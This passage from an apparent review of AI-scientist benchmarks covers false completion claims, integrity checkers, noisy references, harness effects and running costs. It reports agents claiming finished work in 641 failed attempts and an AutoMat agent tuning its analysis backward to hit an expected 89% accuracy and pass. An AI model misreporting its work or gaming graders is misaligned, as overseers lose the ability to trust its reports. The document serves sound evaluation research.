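Ten models made 970 attempts in Claude Code, and 849 of them failed. In 641 of the failures (75.5%), the agent's final message contained words claiming that the work was complete. Sina's *AI科学家会撒谎吗* ("Do AI scientists lie?", 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the same figures and suggests that the agents hadn't noticed their work was unfinished. This explanation fits many of these runs, since a submission worth 95 points could fail because of one missing detail.

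An agent's final message was weak evidence of whether its attempt had passed. Agents claimed completion in 109 of the 121 attempts that passed (90.1%). Of all 750 attempts that ended with such a claim, 14.5% had passed, compared with 12.5% of all attempts. The researchers searched only for wording, which can't distinguish "the task is complete" from "I completed the analysis but couldn't validate it". The claims are most worrying in attempts that scored below 50 points, 61.2% of which included one.

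The AI developer Apodex built the benchmark and tested its own model on it. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes the tasks as an internal collection. The tasks show no obvious sign of favoring the company's model, which passed at most 12.4% of them.

### Results that agents obtain and don't use

An agent can report every number accurately and still draw a conclusion that its own results contradict. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, using the Corral framework. They ran three models in two harnesses more than 25,000 times across eight kinds of task, including running LAMMPS simulations, using a live atomic force microscope and identifying dissolved metals in a simulated chemistry laboratory.

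Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled each step in a sample of the runs as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of mind, and linked the steps that depended on one another. Agents ignored at least one piece of evidence in 68% of the sampled runs, never revised a belief in 71%, and used several independent tests to check the same hypothesis in only 7%. On 25 runs that people also labeled, the model agreed with them 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the people agreed with one another.

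The 68% figure is hard to interpret as a rate of bad science. Agents ignored evidence most often on tasks with a well-defined procedure (82% of runs), yet they did very well on the more guided of these tasks. Simulations print a lot of routine output, and a competent scientist also skips much of it. Skipping routine output counts the same as ignoring a spectrum that rules out the proposed molecule, which is far more serious.

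Ríos-García and colleagues are right that a grader looking only at outcomes can't detect this behavior when the answer happens to be correct. But the models they tested, which also included GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, are now old, and newer ones may use evidence better. GPT-5.6 Terra, assessing the trajectories from *FrontierChallenge*, gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 3.95 out of 4 for basing its claims on what it had observed. Yet Opus 5 passed only about 60% of the integrity items in *Into the Unknown* and none of the full checks. The judges and the tasks differed, and writing a research paper gives an agent many more chances to misdescribe what it did than completing a fixed list of deliverables.

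### What each defense can detect

Benchmark builders have five main defenses, and each deals with some of the four cases better than others.

| Defense | Invented number | Unsupported number | Shortcut | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline environment | No | No | Prevents copying from the web | No |
| Hidden reference | Only if the value is wrong | Only if the value is wrong | Prevents copying from the test's own files | Only if the value is wrong |
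| Checks on files and logs | Often | Often, if the check considers what each value describes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Clean replay | Yes, unless the submitted code contains the value | Yes, if the grader compares the report with the new output | Removes leftover files | No, because the rerun repeats the error |
| Manual reading | Usually | Usually | Usually, if there is a full record | Often, with the right expert |

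Offline environments and hidden references serve mainly to prevent shortcuts and do little to detect them. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research, keeps its grading program, final tests and reference solutions private. *FrontierChallenge* separates its references from the files the agent can see and has kept another 203 tasks unpublished. These measures can't stop a model from recalling an answer it saw in training. Working offline is also less realistic, because real researchers look things up. *Into the Unknown* therefore allows internet access, which it can do because the scientists knew of no published version of the follow-ups that an agent could find.

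Checks on files vary enormously in quality. The simplest one asks whether a reported number appears anywhere in the agent's output. In the hand-labeled samples, this test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that also compares the words around the number with the words attached to each matching value in the files:

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

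Here *C* is the set of meaningful words around the number in the paper, and *E* is the set attached to the value in the file. For example, if the paper's sentence has nine such words and the file entry has four, with three in common, there are ten different words in all, so *s* is 3 / (√10 × √9), or about 0.32. The checker certifies a number if *s* is at least 0.12 and the true value scores higher than up to ten slightly altered versions of it.

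Of the 85 numbers the checker certified in the labeled samples, 78 were traceable, and it certified only 1.3% of the altered values. But it missed about half of the traceable numbers in those samples, so a failure to certify is not evidence of misconduct. Given the same excerpts, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95% of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. On the labeled numbers that hadn't influenced the checker's tuning, the two methods agreed on 52, 51 of which were traceable.

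Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 of the 135 submissions:

| Agent | Submissions passing the integrity check (of 15) | Integrity items passed | Numbers the checker certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 17% |

Opus 5.5 did well with the judge but badly with the checker. The judge has only two or three items per submission about tracing numbers, so the researchers hypothesize that it may have looked mainly at headline results, which Opus 5.5 usually reported correctly. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain because the checker could process only four of its submissions.

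Checking logs also works only if the logs are genuine and complete. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a transcript isn't enough to restore the environment an agent worked in, so missing code, images or runtime information can leave a discrepancy unresolved. Clean replay deals with this by regenerating the evidence. It is the strongest automatic defense against invented numbers, but it would also reproduce the wrong value of 1.8 from the agent that forgot the box-size correction.

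Telling an honest error from the other cases usually takes a person who can read both the science and the files. Even then, the labels can vary. Two annotators in the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues agreed on 45 of 48 numbers, but when one of them relabeled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier labels, only 15 received the same label.

An expert who reads only the finished paper can't tell if the agent did nine runs and reported ten, but may notice problems that checking the files would not reveal. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help. But the researchers who wrote the two papers rejected the results, partly because the agents had misjudged what makes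 research worth publishing and kept pursuing dead ends.

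## Whether the reference answers are right and what a score measures

An agent that runs every calculation it reports and makes no mistakes still scores zero if its answer differs from the reference answer by more than the tolerance. This can happen because two correct simulations of the same liquid seldom give exactly the same number.

### How often two correct runs agree

Suppose a benchmark's builders run a simulation once to get the reference answer, and an agent later repeats it correctly. Each result contains some random error, because the atoms start with different velocities and the run has to stop at some point. If each error has a standard deviation of σ percent, the gap between the two results has a standard deviation of √2 σ. The chance that they agree within a tolerance of τ percent is

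$$P = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right) - 1$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations. With 3% error and a 5% tolerance, the fraction in brackets is 5/4.24, or 1.18, and *P* is about 0.76. A flawless agent would fail about one time in four. If the problem asks for three independent quantities and all of them have to match, it would pass only 0.76³, or 44%, of the time.

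| Random error in each run | One quantity agrees | Three quantities all agree | One quantity agrees, if the reference is the average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2% | 92% | 79% | 98% |
| 3% | 76% | 44% | 89% |
| 5% | 52% | 14% | 66% |

Random errors of 2% would produce the 92% match rate of MDGYM's human experts, but the typical error wasn't necessarily 2%. Some of the mismatches may have been mistakes, and the noise was probably uneven, since a thermostat controls an average temperature far more precisely than a short run measures a viscosity. Kumar and colleagues also gave the experts the files describing the atoms and their bonds, which removed some choices on which competent people differ. So 92% may be too optimistic for the noisiest quantities.

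Error in the reference does more damage than error in an agent's run, because every agent is graded against the same reference. Suppose the random error is 3% and the reference is 6% too high, which would occur in about one in 44 tasks. Correct runs would then pass only about 40% of the time, and testing more agents or allowing more attempts wouldn't reveal why. The obvious remedy is to average several reference runs, which the builders need to do only once.

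A fixed percentage tolerance can also be too loose. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 astrophysics papers, whose authors supplied a tolerance for each of their own results. One task asks how many stars in a catalog meet four criteria, and the answer is 864,268. Counting involves no randomness, so a correct agent should get exactly that number. A 5% tolerance would accept an answer that was off by 43,000 stars, perhaps because the agent had ignored one of the criteria.

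CORE-Bench's tolerances can also be too generous. Its builders derived them from three runs of each paper's code, and three runs estimate the spread so poorly that a 95% prediction interval has to extend about five standard deviations either side of the average.

### Other installations and incomplete papers

More careful averaging won't help if the agent's computer, or its reading of the task, differs from the builders'. When Liu and colleagues imported molecular dynamics tasks from MDArena into Crucible Bench, they accepted only the 33 of 50 that had a reference solution earning full credit in their own environment. The other 17 may have been sound in their original environment, but an agent that failed one of them in the new environment might have done nothing wrong.

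Different programs can agree closely when everything else is the same. *Implementation and Validation of an OpenMM Plugin for the Deep Potential Representation* tested one machine-learned model of water in two simulation programs. The diffusion coefficient was 0.530 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second in LAMMPS and 0.542 × 10⁻⁹ in OpenMM, a difference of about 2%.

Settings that a task leaves open can matter much more. In *On the accurate calculation of the dielectric constant and the diffusion coefficient* (2010), the diffusion coefficient of another water model, SPC/E, rose 21%, from 1.97 to 2.39 × 10⁻⁹, as the box grew from 216 molecules to 16,000, although the method of analysis stayed the same. Unless a task specifies the box size or requires the size correction, competent work will fall outside its tolerance.

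Published papers often leave out such settings, which is the main reason CompMat-Bench's reference answers sometimes differ from the published values. Zhang and colleagues use their own reproductions as references to keep them consistent with the instructions agents receive. But an agent could fail if it guessed the original paper's settings and reproduced the published number.

The grader's range checks reduce this risk. For example, the results of a density functional calculation converge as the cutoff, a numerical limit, increases, so the grader sets a minimum cutoff and accepts anything higher. A researcher with a PhD in a related field also reviewed each task and asked, among other things, whether an essentially correct answer could fail.

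### Agreement with software and agreement with nature

The two programs that gave diffusion coefficients of 0.53 and 0.54 were both simulating water, whose measured value is about 2.3. Their results agreed to within 2%, but both were too low by a factor of about four. The agreement showed, as intended, that the new OpenMM code ran the model correctly, not that the model described water well.

TIP3P, the popular water model discussed earlier, errs in the other direction and makes water diffuse too fast. Rosas Jiménez, Fábián and Hummer (2024), in *Faster Sampling in Molecular Dynamics Simulations with TIP3P-F Water*, give a size-corrected value of 6.22 × 10⁻⁹ m²/s at 298 kelvin. Paschek and colleagues cite two laboratory measurements at the same temperature, 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ and 2.299 × 10⁻⁹ m²/s. A correct TIP3P simulation therefore gives about 2.7 times the measured value. More computationally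 demanding physics doesn't reliably remove such gaps. *Systematic trends in water properties across Jacob's ladder density functionals* tested many versions of density functional theory and found nearly all of them made water diffuse considerably too slowly.

Published diffusion coefficients vary even for a single water model, TIP3P. *Diffusion coefficient and shear viscosity of rigid water models* (2012) cites 6.05, and *Towards the correct microscopic structure of aqueous CsCl solutions* (2022) gives 5.49. If a benchmark used 6.22 as its reference with a 5% tolerance, 6.05 would pass and 5.49 would fail. Differences in box size, temperature or the exact variant of the model could explain the spread. Temperature alone has a large effect, since Rosas Jiménez and colleagues got 7.05 at 310 kelvin (body temperature).

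A reference answer that disagrees with experiment is a better test of whether the agent ran the simulation. An agent that skips the simulation and writes down the textbook value, 2.3, will fail a task that uses the less realistic TIP3P model. It will pass the same task with TIP4P/2005, because that model happens to reproduce the measured value almost exactly.

### Simulated, measured and predicted references

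Crucible Bench uses several kinds of reference answers, which test different abilities. Its reference molecular energies come from more accurate calculations, so an agent passes by choosing a good method and carrying it out. Its reference reaction yields are laboratory measurements. No program can calculate most yields reliably, so an agent could use every tool correctly and still miss by far more than the 10 points allowed.

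Measured references also contain the mistakes in the scientific record. One of Crucible's sources, a large database of reactions extracted automatically from patents, labels palladium, a metal catalyst, as a solvent in thousands of reactions. Liu and colleagues discarded 52,940 reactions with conflicting conditions and another 24,536 in which the question already contained the answer.

Some of the drug-design tasks, which come from SMDD-Bench, use a prediction by another AI model, Boltz-2, as the reference. This lets the grader score molecules that nobody has made, but when Boltz-2 is wrong about a protein, the error affects every agent's score.

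*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) comes closest to using nature as the reference. Its 52 tasks come from the records of real laboratories. The agent gets what a laboratory knew at some point, designs experiments within a budget, and writes a report that a grader compares with what the laboratory later found. In one case, a protein reading that seemed to come from cells turned out to come from soap in the buffer solution.

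Since no laboratory can redo its experiments for every agent, a second AI agent stands in for the laboratory. It looks up the recorded measurement if there is one, and otherwise runs a small program fitted to the laboratory's data. Wan and Zhu tested this by replaying requests that the real laboratories had made. A language model that had seen only the task description gave readings that deviated from the record 41% of the time. With the laboratory's files, a model deviated 14% of the time, and their agent deviated 2% of the time. When they hid some recorded conditions and rebuilt the programs without them, the programs had a median error of 2.47%.

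An expert's approach to the tasks scores 97.8 out of 100 in this setting, so the tasks are solvable. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 45.0. The reference answers are only as reliable as the laboratories' later conclusions, but an agent can't pass by reproducing simulator results that don't match the real world.

### Valid grading and valid tasks

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways a test can mislead. A benchmark has *outcome validity* if the grader passes an agent exactly when it has completed the task. It has *task validity* if an agent can complete the task exactly when it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

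A review of ten popular agent benchmarks, none of them about scientific simulation, found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. In τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests, 38% of the airline tasks were deliberately impossible, and on those tasks the grader passed any agent that left the database unchanged. An agent that returned nothing therefore scored 38% and beat one based on GPT-4o. Errors can also lower scores. In the web browser section of OSWorld, changes to websites had broken 13 of 46 tasks, which lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points.

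The grader in CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, counted a certain attack as successful if the word SLEEP appeared in a database log, but the word could appear there even if the command never ran. This inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. A science benchmark could easily make the same kind of mistake, for example by accepting the existence of a GROMACS log as proof that a simulation was sound.

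Random noise in a reference answer is a problem of outcome validity, because the grader can fail an agent that has done the task correctly. If an agent can copy a temperature from the prompt, the problem is one of task validity, because it can get the right number without simulating anything. Whether a TIP3P task is valid depends on what the builders claim it measures. Many disputes about whether a benchmark is "realistic" are probably more about such claims than about the tasks themselves.

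Zhu and colleagues built a checklist from these cases that recommends running a known solution through the grader, as Crucible's builders did with the MDArena tasks, and including suitable baselines. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the checklist to its own benchmark and identifies the lack of a human baseline as the main gap. Most of the science benchmarks also lack one, so nobody knows what score a competent researcher would get on them.

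### The model or the harness

Even if every reference answer is right, a score measures a model together with the harness it runs in. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, including CORE-Bench, SciCode and ScienceAgentBench. On CORE-Bench, a harness written for the benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a test of operating websites, Claude models did better in one harness and OpenAI's models in another, so neither harness gave a neutral ranking.

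Higher reasoning settings didn't reliably improve accuracy, which stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons. The researchers had a language model read the logs from three of the benchmarks and found that agents had met an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Some of those failures are probably weak evidence of the model's ability, though the agent might have failed even without the obstacle.

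Claude Opus 4.5's gain on CORE-Bench was part of a larger change in the ranking when the leaderboard team tried Claude Code. The scores below come from *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* and predate the grading corrections.

| Model | Team's harness | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
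| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 goes from first place to last. With 45 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about 12 to 15 points either way, so chance could explain the drop in Opus 4.1's score, but it can't plausibly explain the 36-point gain for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored only 33% in the team's general-purpose harness, according to the leaderboard page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.

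Harness effects aren't always this large. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 85 of CompMat-Bench's 94 single tasks in one harness and 86 in Codex. On SciWorkBench, the average score hardly changed between harnesses, but the ranking did.

By October 2026 the leaderboard's records covered 29,923 runs, 54 models and 13 harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that many combinations of model and harness are missing, so the records only partly separate the model's contribution from the harness's. A harness's effect also seems to depend on the model. In the CORE-Bench results, Claude Code raised one model's score by 36 points and lowered another's by 9, so any estimate that assumes a harness adds the same amount to every model would be badly wrong about Claude Code.

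Builders can run every model in the same harness, which makes the comparison cleaner, or run each model in the harness its users would choose, which makes the scores more useful to those users. Wan and Zhu ran GPT models in Codex and all the others in Claude Code, so their ranking compares combinations of model and harness. That is reasonable for a laboratory deciding what to buy, but it is a poor way to determine which model knows more science.

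### Time limits and remembered answers

A time limit can make a test measure speed rather than ability, as it did for the CompMat-Bench model that passed 27 more tasks when given more time. Ye and colleagues allowed six hours per paper, but in most attempts the agent stopped earlier because it concluded that it had finished or could not solve the remaining problem. A longer limit would have made little difference to those attempts.

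Memory of the source paper is harder to rule out. Ye and colleagues masked the results in each manuscript before giving it to the agent, to prevent copying. They also asked models to answer without doing any computation, and the success rates stayed below 9%. Memory could still help more than this figure suggests, because an agent that vaguely remembers a result can use it to choose between two analyses, even if it couldn't have stated the number.

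*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* measures recall separately for each of 1,652 pairs of task and model (118 tasks and 14 models) by asking the model for the published formula without showing it any data. The target is the best published formula, because recalling a weaker one couldn't explain why a model had beaten the benchmark's reference score.

Two studies of social science found little sign that models recalled the papers. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reported remembering 14 of 180 papers. When it was asked for the main effect size (the difference between two groups in standard deviations), none of the values it remembered was within 0.20 of the original. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gave agents anonymized data and code, and the agents rarely identified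 the source paper.

Neither result necessarily applies to a famous physical constant, which a model will have seen many thousands of times. Failing to name a paper is also weak evidence that a model has learned nothing from it. TwinLab-Bench more directly compares tasks whose source Claude Opus 5.5 could name with tasks it didn't recognize. The model scored 43.3 on the tasks it recognized and 43.2 on the others, so recognition made no visible difference, although the recognized tasks could have been harder.

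Any protection a benchmark gets from using recent papers is temporary. CompMat-Bench excluded studies that were public before August 2025, but models trained in 2027 will probably have all 15 of its sources in their training data.

### What scientists ask for

A benchmark can have correct reference answers, a fair harness and no leaked answers, and still consist of tasks that few scientists need done. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) built *K-Bench* from real requests to a web application for scientific work run by their company, K-Dense. They drew 200 sessions at random from about 18,000 and kept the user's first message and attached files unchanged. Removing requests that at least one model refused left 178 tasks. Nine models each attempted every task once. *AstaBench* (2025) had included problems inspired by real requests, but not the requests themselves.

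These tasks differ a lot from a molecular dynamics problem. Seventy percent came with files, most commonly Word documents. Two thirds were life science or clinical questions, and under a tenth were about chemistry, drug design or materials. Many requests left part of the goal unstated, and almost none had a known correct answer.

A request's attached files and length affected its difficulty more than its scientific field did. At least two of the three AI judges rated the work fully successful in 51% of runs without attachments and in 24% of runs with four or more. The strongest models did almost as well with attached files as without them, so a benchmark of short, self-contained questions would understate the differences between models. The models produced no file in 47.9% of all runs.

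Grading is the weak point of this test. There were no reference answers, so three AI judges scored each run from 0 to 10, where 8 meant that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order but disagreed about how high the scores should be. Two judges gave two models an average of at least 8, while the third judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave no model an average that high. No human graded any of the runs, so nobody knows which judge was closest to what a scientist would accept.

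The top of the ranking is unreliable too. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first, 0.42 points ahead of Claude Opus 5, but it was also one of the judges. Adjusted for its overall strictness, its scores favored its own work by 0.83 points. Both other judges ranked Opus 5 first.

K-Bench therefore has realistic tasks but uncertain grading, while MDGYM is graded more reliably and covers much less of what scientists do. K-Bench's sample may not represent scientists well either, because people who paste a request into a web application may not be the people who run week-long simulations on a cluster. A real user would also normally reply to the first answer instead of accepting or rejecting it. The models ran without the databases and scientific tools that K-Dense's customers get, so the scores don't measure the product those customers used.

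In *SciAgentArena*, Liu, Wang and colleagues based about 200 tasks on needs they saw emerging in five areas of biomedicine, from drug discovery to patient records. They tested 18 agents, built on models that are now old, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and checked the agents' work step by step. No agent was best at everything. The agents did well when the analysis was clearly specified and poorly when they had to explore or find something new, and they tended to use popular default methods instead of ones that suited the data. Results also varied between identical runs, which is a reason to be wary of K-Bench's results from single attempts.

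One group of tasks in *SciAgentArena* tests whether an agent checks that a request makes scientific sense before carrying it out. Agents often went ahead even when the premise was invalid. A benchmark in which every task has a correct numerical answer can't detect this failure, because its builders have already removed the requests a good scientist would question.

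## What the tests cost and who can run them

Realistic tasks, well-checked reference answers and repeated runs all cost money. Building a test takes scientists' time, and each attempt uses computing and model calls. Some tests also need commercial software, so a group without the licence can't run them, however much computing it can afford.

### Building the tasks

Terminal-Bench received 920 proposals for Terminal-Bench-Science. Reviewers approved 464, contributors built 386, and version 0.1 included 70, or 7.6% of the proposals. SciWorkBench admitted 98 of 647 candidates (15.1%) after automated checks, review by independent experts and trial runs with agents. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rate to their strict criteria.

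These two rates aren't directly comparable, because a proposal to Terminal-Bench was only an idea for a task. Terminal-Bench accepted 18% of the tasks that people had built, which is close to SciWorkBench's rate.

A benchmark's acceptance rate depends heavily on who submitted the candidate tasks, and a low rate doesn't show how many faulty tasks the reviewers missed. AutoMat, a benchmark of claims from materials science, kept 85 of 96 candidates. That high rate is no reason to think its tasks are worse, since it's probably the result of its builders working with the scientists who had done the original studies.

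Selecting for difficulty can raise the share of faulty tasks. Suppose 5 of 100 candidate tasks have a wrong reference answer that no agent will match, and agents can solve 70% of the other 95. If reviewers keep only the tasks that agents fail, they keep about 28 sound tasks and all 5 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 15%. Terminal-Bench guards against this by running a known solution through each grader, which catches impossible tasks but misses those whose known solution is wrong.

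*PaperBenchX* reports more than 1,000 hours of doctoral-level work on 93 tasks, or a little over ten hours each, but no acceptance rate. For each task, an expert chose a claim, wrote a working solution, turned the requirements into a rubric and reran everything in a clean environment. Two other experts then reviewed the task, and any failure sent it back to an earlier stage.

Ten hours is enough for a serious check, but the time spent on a task doesn't measure its quality. A human baseline would be more useful evidence, but most of these benchmarks lack one.

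### Running the simulations

AutoMat, described in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), is among the most expensive of these benchmarks to run. An agent receives one of 85 claims taken from 10 papers, along with the paper and sometimes supporting files, and has to produce evidence for or against the claim. Each run may use up to 96 processor cores for 72 hours, plus a graphics processor if the claim involves machine learning.

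A language model grades each run from 1 to 5 using the experts' procedure, which the agent never sees. A score of 4 or 5 counts as a success. Experts also scored 40 of the runs without seeing the model's grades, and they agreed with the model about whether the run succeeded in 38 cases. In the other two, the experts passed the run and the model failed it.

Claude Code with Opus 4.6 did best of the five agents, succeeding on 53% of the claims. Codex with GPT-5.4 did worst, with 23%. Both models are well behind the best of late 2026. Success also depended on what the agent had to work with:

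- When it had to reconstruct the calculation mainly from the paper, every agent except Opus 4.6 had a success rate near zero.
- With the original study's code, data or trained models, the agents succeeded 37% to 71% of the time.
- With finished simulation output to interpret, they succeeded 36% to 45% of the time.

The last result shows that a task can cost little to run and still be hard. These tasks needed little or no new simulation, but the agents failed more than half of them.

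The agents also did not always use the computing available to them. In one task, an agent had to simulate how an extra bromine atom moves through a crystal. It correctly noticed that the supplied input was for a missing atom instead, with 159 atoms where the task needed 161. It gave up after less than nine minutes of its 72 hours without trying to build the right structure, partly because it judged that the calculation would take too much computing.

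Another agent succeeded by working backward from the expected answer. The claim was that a trained model was about 89% accurate within a certain temperature range. The agent didn't know which of 35 input columns held the temperature, so it picked a likely one, tried several ranges and kept the one that gave an accuracy closest to 89%. It had chosen the wrong column, but its answer of 88.94% earned a 4.

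Huang and colleagues also tested Opus 4.6 without letting it run anything. It identified the expected result for 73 of the 85 claims, but on 28 claims it understood the science well and still got the method and settings badly wrong. A cheaper test in which agents only explained the claim would have missed most of the difficulty.

PaperBenchX sets time limits of 4 to 72 hours, with a median of 7. Its agents took 5.55 hours on average, so the 930 attempts add up to about 5,160 hours, or seven months if run one after another. Clean replay then repeats much of the computing. The optical grating task allows seven hours for the agent and up to six more for replay and grading.

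A few large tasks can take up most of the computing time. Of the 12 published PaperBenchX tasks, the three that use the antenna simulator HFSS allow 24, 48 and 72 hours on 32 processors. The other nine allow 5 to 18 hours on eight processors. If every agent used its full allowance, the three HFSS tasks would take 89% of the processor time.

### A simple estimate of the bill

The cost of running a benchmark is roughly

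$$\text{cost} = N \times A \times R \times (hp + m)$$

where *N* is the number of tasks, *A* the number of agents and *R* the number of times each agent repeats each task. An attempt uses *h* core-hours at a price *p*, plus model calls costing *m*.

If 10 agents each tried 90 tasks 3 times, they would make 2,700 attempts. At 50 core-hours per attempt, the test would use 135,000 core-hours. If a core-hour costs 5 cents and the model calls cost $5 per attempt, the computing would cost $6,750 and the model calls $13,500, for a total of $20,250.

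At these assumed prices, computing becomes the larger cost only when an attempt uses more than 100 core-hours. A full-length AutoMat run would use 6,912 core-hours, or about $346 in computing. All 425 runs at full length would use 2.9 million core-hours and cost almost $150,000, but the actual totals must be much lower because some agents stopped within minutes.

The balance between computing costs and model-call costs varies widely. *MatHarness* (2026) describes an AI system that carried out a research project using density functional theory. The project took about 970 hours on graphics processors, while the model calls cost at most a few tens of dollars. The model-call figure is an estimate from the price of individual calls, because nobody kept a complete record. In DiscoveryWorld, model calls made up almost the whole cost, at $25 to $83 per task.

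Testers can save money by running each agent on a task only once, but a single run doesn't show how reliably the agent solves it. *MarkovSim* (2026), which presents a harness for engineering simulations, warns that an agent may solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. AutoMat and PaperBenchX both report a single scored run per agent and task.

Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent results, so halving it takes four times as many. The $20,250 bill becomes $81,000. But there are two ways to quadruple the number of attempts, and they don't have the same effect. The standard error of an agent's average score on new tasks of the same kind is

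$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{task}} + V_{\text{run}}/R}{N}}$$

where *V*<sub>task</sub> measures how much the agent's chance of success differs between tasks, and *V*<sub>run</sub> measures how much its results vary when it repeats the same task. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the two add up to 0.25. The table assumes that 0.15 comes from the tasks and 0.10 from the runs.

| Design | Core-hours for 10 agents | Error on these same tasks | Error on new tasks |
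|---|---|---|---|
| 90 tasks, 3 repeats | 135,000 | 1.9 points | 4.5 points |
| 90 tasks, 12 repeats | 540,000 | 1.0 points | 4.2 points |
| 360 tasks, 3 repeats | 540,000 | 1.0 points | 2.3 points |

More repeats give a better measurement of how an agent does on these 90 tasks, but they add little information about how it would do on others. Learning more about that requires building 270 new tasks, which would take about 2,700 hours of expert work at PaperBenchX's rate of about ten hours each. At $100 an hour, the new tasks would cost $270,000, ten times as much as the 540,000 core-hours needed to run the enlarged benchmark.

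Precomputation lowers *h* but doesn't reduce the number of tasks to build. In CompMat-Bench, it cut the computing for single tasks to about 2% of what full workflows used. A benchmark that only compares two agents needs fewer tasks, because both agents attempt the same ones and much of the variation in difficulty cancels out.

### Commercial and open software

Two engineering benchmarks show how the choice of software affects who can use a test. *FEABench* (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested models on COMSOL Multiphysics, a commercial program for finite element analysis, a method that divides an object into small pieces and solves the equations for heat, stress or other physics across them. *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) used OpenFOAM, a free fluid dynamics program whose code anyone can inspect.

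| | FEABench | CFDLLMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks for the simulator | 15 checked by hand, 200 extracted automatically | 110 basic and 16 advanced |
| Other tasks | None | 90 multiple-choice questions, 24 Python problems |
| Best result for running the simulator | 88% of lines of code worked | 84% of basic and 63% of advanced cases ran |
| Best result for accuracy | 1 of the 15 within 10% | 34% of basic and 25% of advanced cases |

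The AI models in both tests are now old, and the scores mainly show how large the gap can be between producing a simulation that runs and getting the right answer. The only answer scored as accurate in FEABench was an accident. The correct temperature was 18.3 °C, and the agent's simulation gave 20 °C, COMSOL's default. The answer passed because it was 9% too high in degrees Celsius. In kelvin the error is only 0.6%, so even a 1% tolerance would have accepted it.

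CFDLLMBench's accuracy test is also looser than it looks. It compares the whole velocity or pressure field with a reference and accepts a normalized squared error of up to 10%:

$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i y_i^2}$$

Here *y*<sub>i</sub> is the reference value at point *i* and *ŷ*<sub>i</sub> is the agent's. If every value is 30% too high, the NMSE is 0.3², or 9%, and the simulation passes. Somasekharan and colleagues treat the 10% limit on squared error as if it were a 10% limit on relative error when they defend it as normal engineering practice. A typical error of 10% corresponds to an NMSE limit of 1%. Under that limit, the best success rate on the basic cases falls from 33.6% to 26.4%.

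On the same benchmark, the best model answered 92% of the cheap multiple-choice questions on fluid dynamics correctly, but no model solved more than 14% of the Python problems. An average OpenFOAM run cost $6.56 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate model, and $0.42 with GPT-4o.

FEABench also tested a general coding agent that wrote its own Python programs instead of using COMSOL. It got within 10% of the correct answer on 4 of the 15 problems. This approach doesn't need a COMSOL licence, but it tests different skills, because the agent has to write the equations and a way of solving them from scratch instead of operating the software that engineers use.

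### What outsiders can check

A researcher needs a COMSOL licence to run a FEABench solution and see what answer it gives. Somasekharan and colleagues put the price at several thousand dollars a year, which is a large expense for a student who wants to verify a single published score, though a small one for an engineering company. Without a licence, a researcher can still check whether the solution uses real COMSOL features and matches the reference code. The problems are easier to reuse, because their answers should hardly depend on which program is used to solve them. *MarkovSim* took two of its six test problems from FEABench.

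CFDLLMBench comes with its code, its reference cases and a container that holds the software, and other groups have used it. *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* (2026) raised the best success rate on the 16 advanced cases from 25% to 44%. After a case-by-case review, the paper also concludes that its agent sometimes divided the space around a complex shape into better cells than the reference did. If that is right, an agent could lose marks for doing better than the reference, a problem that could be noticed only because the reference cases are public.

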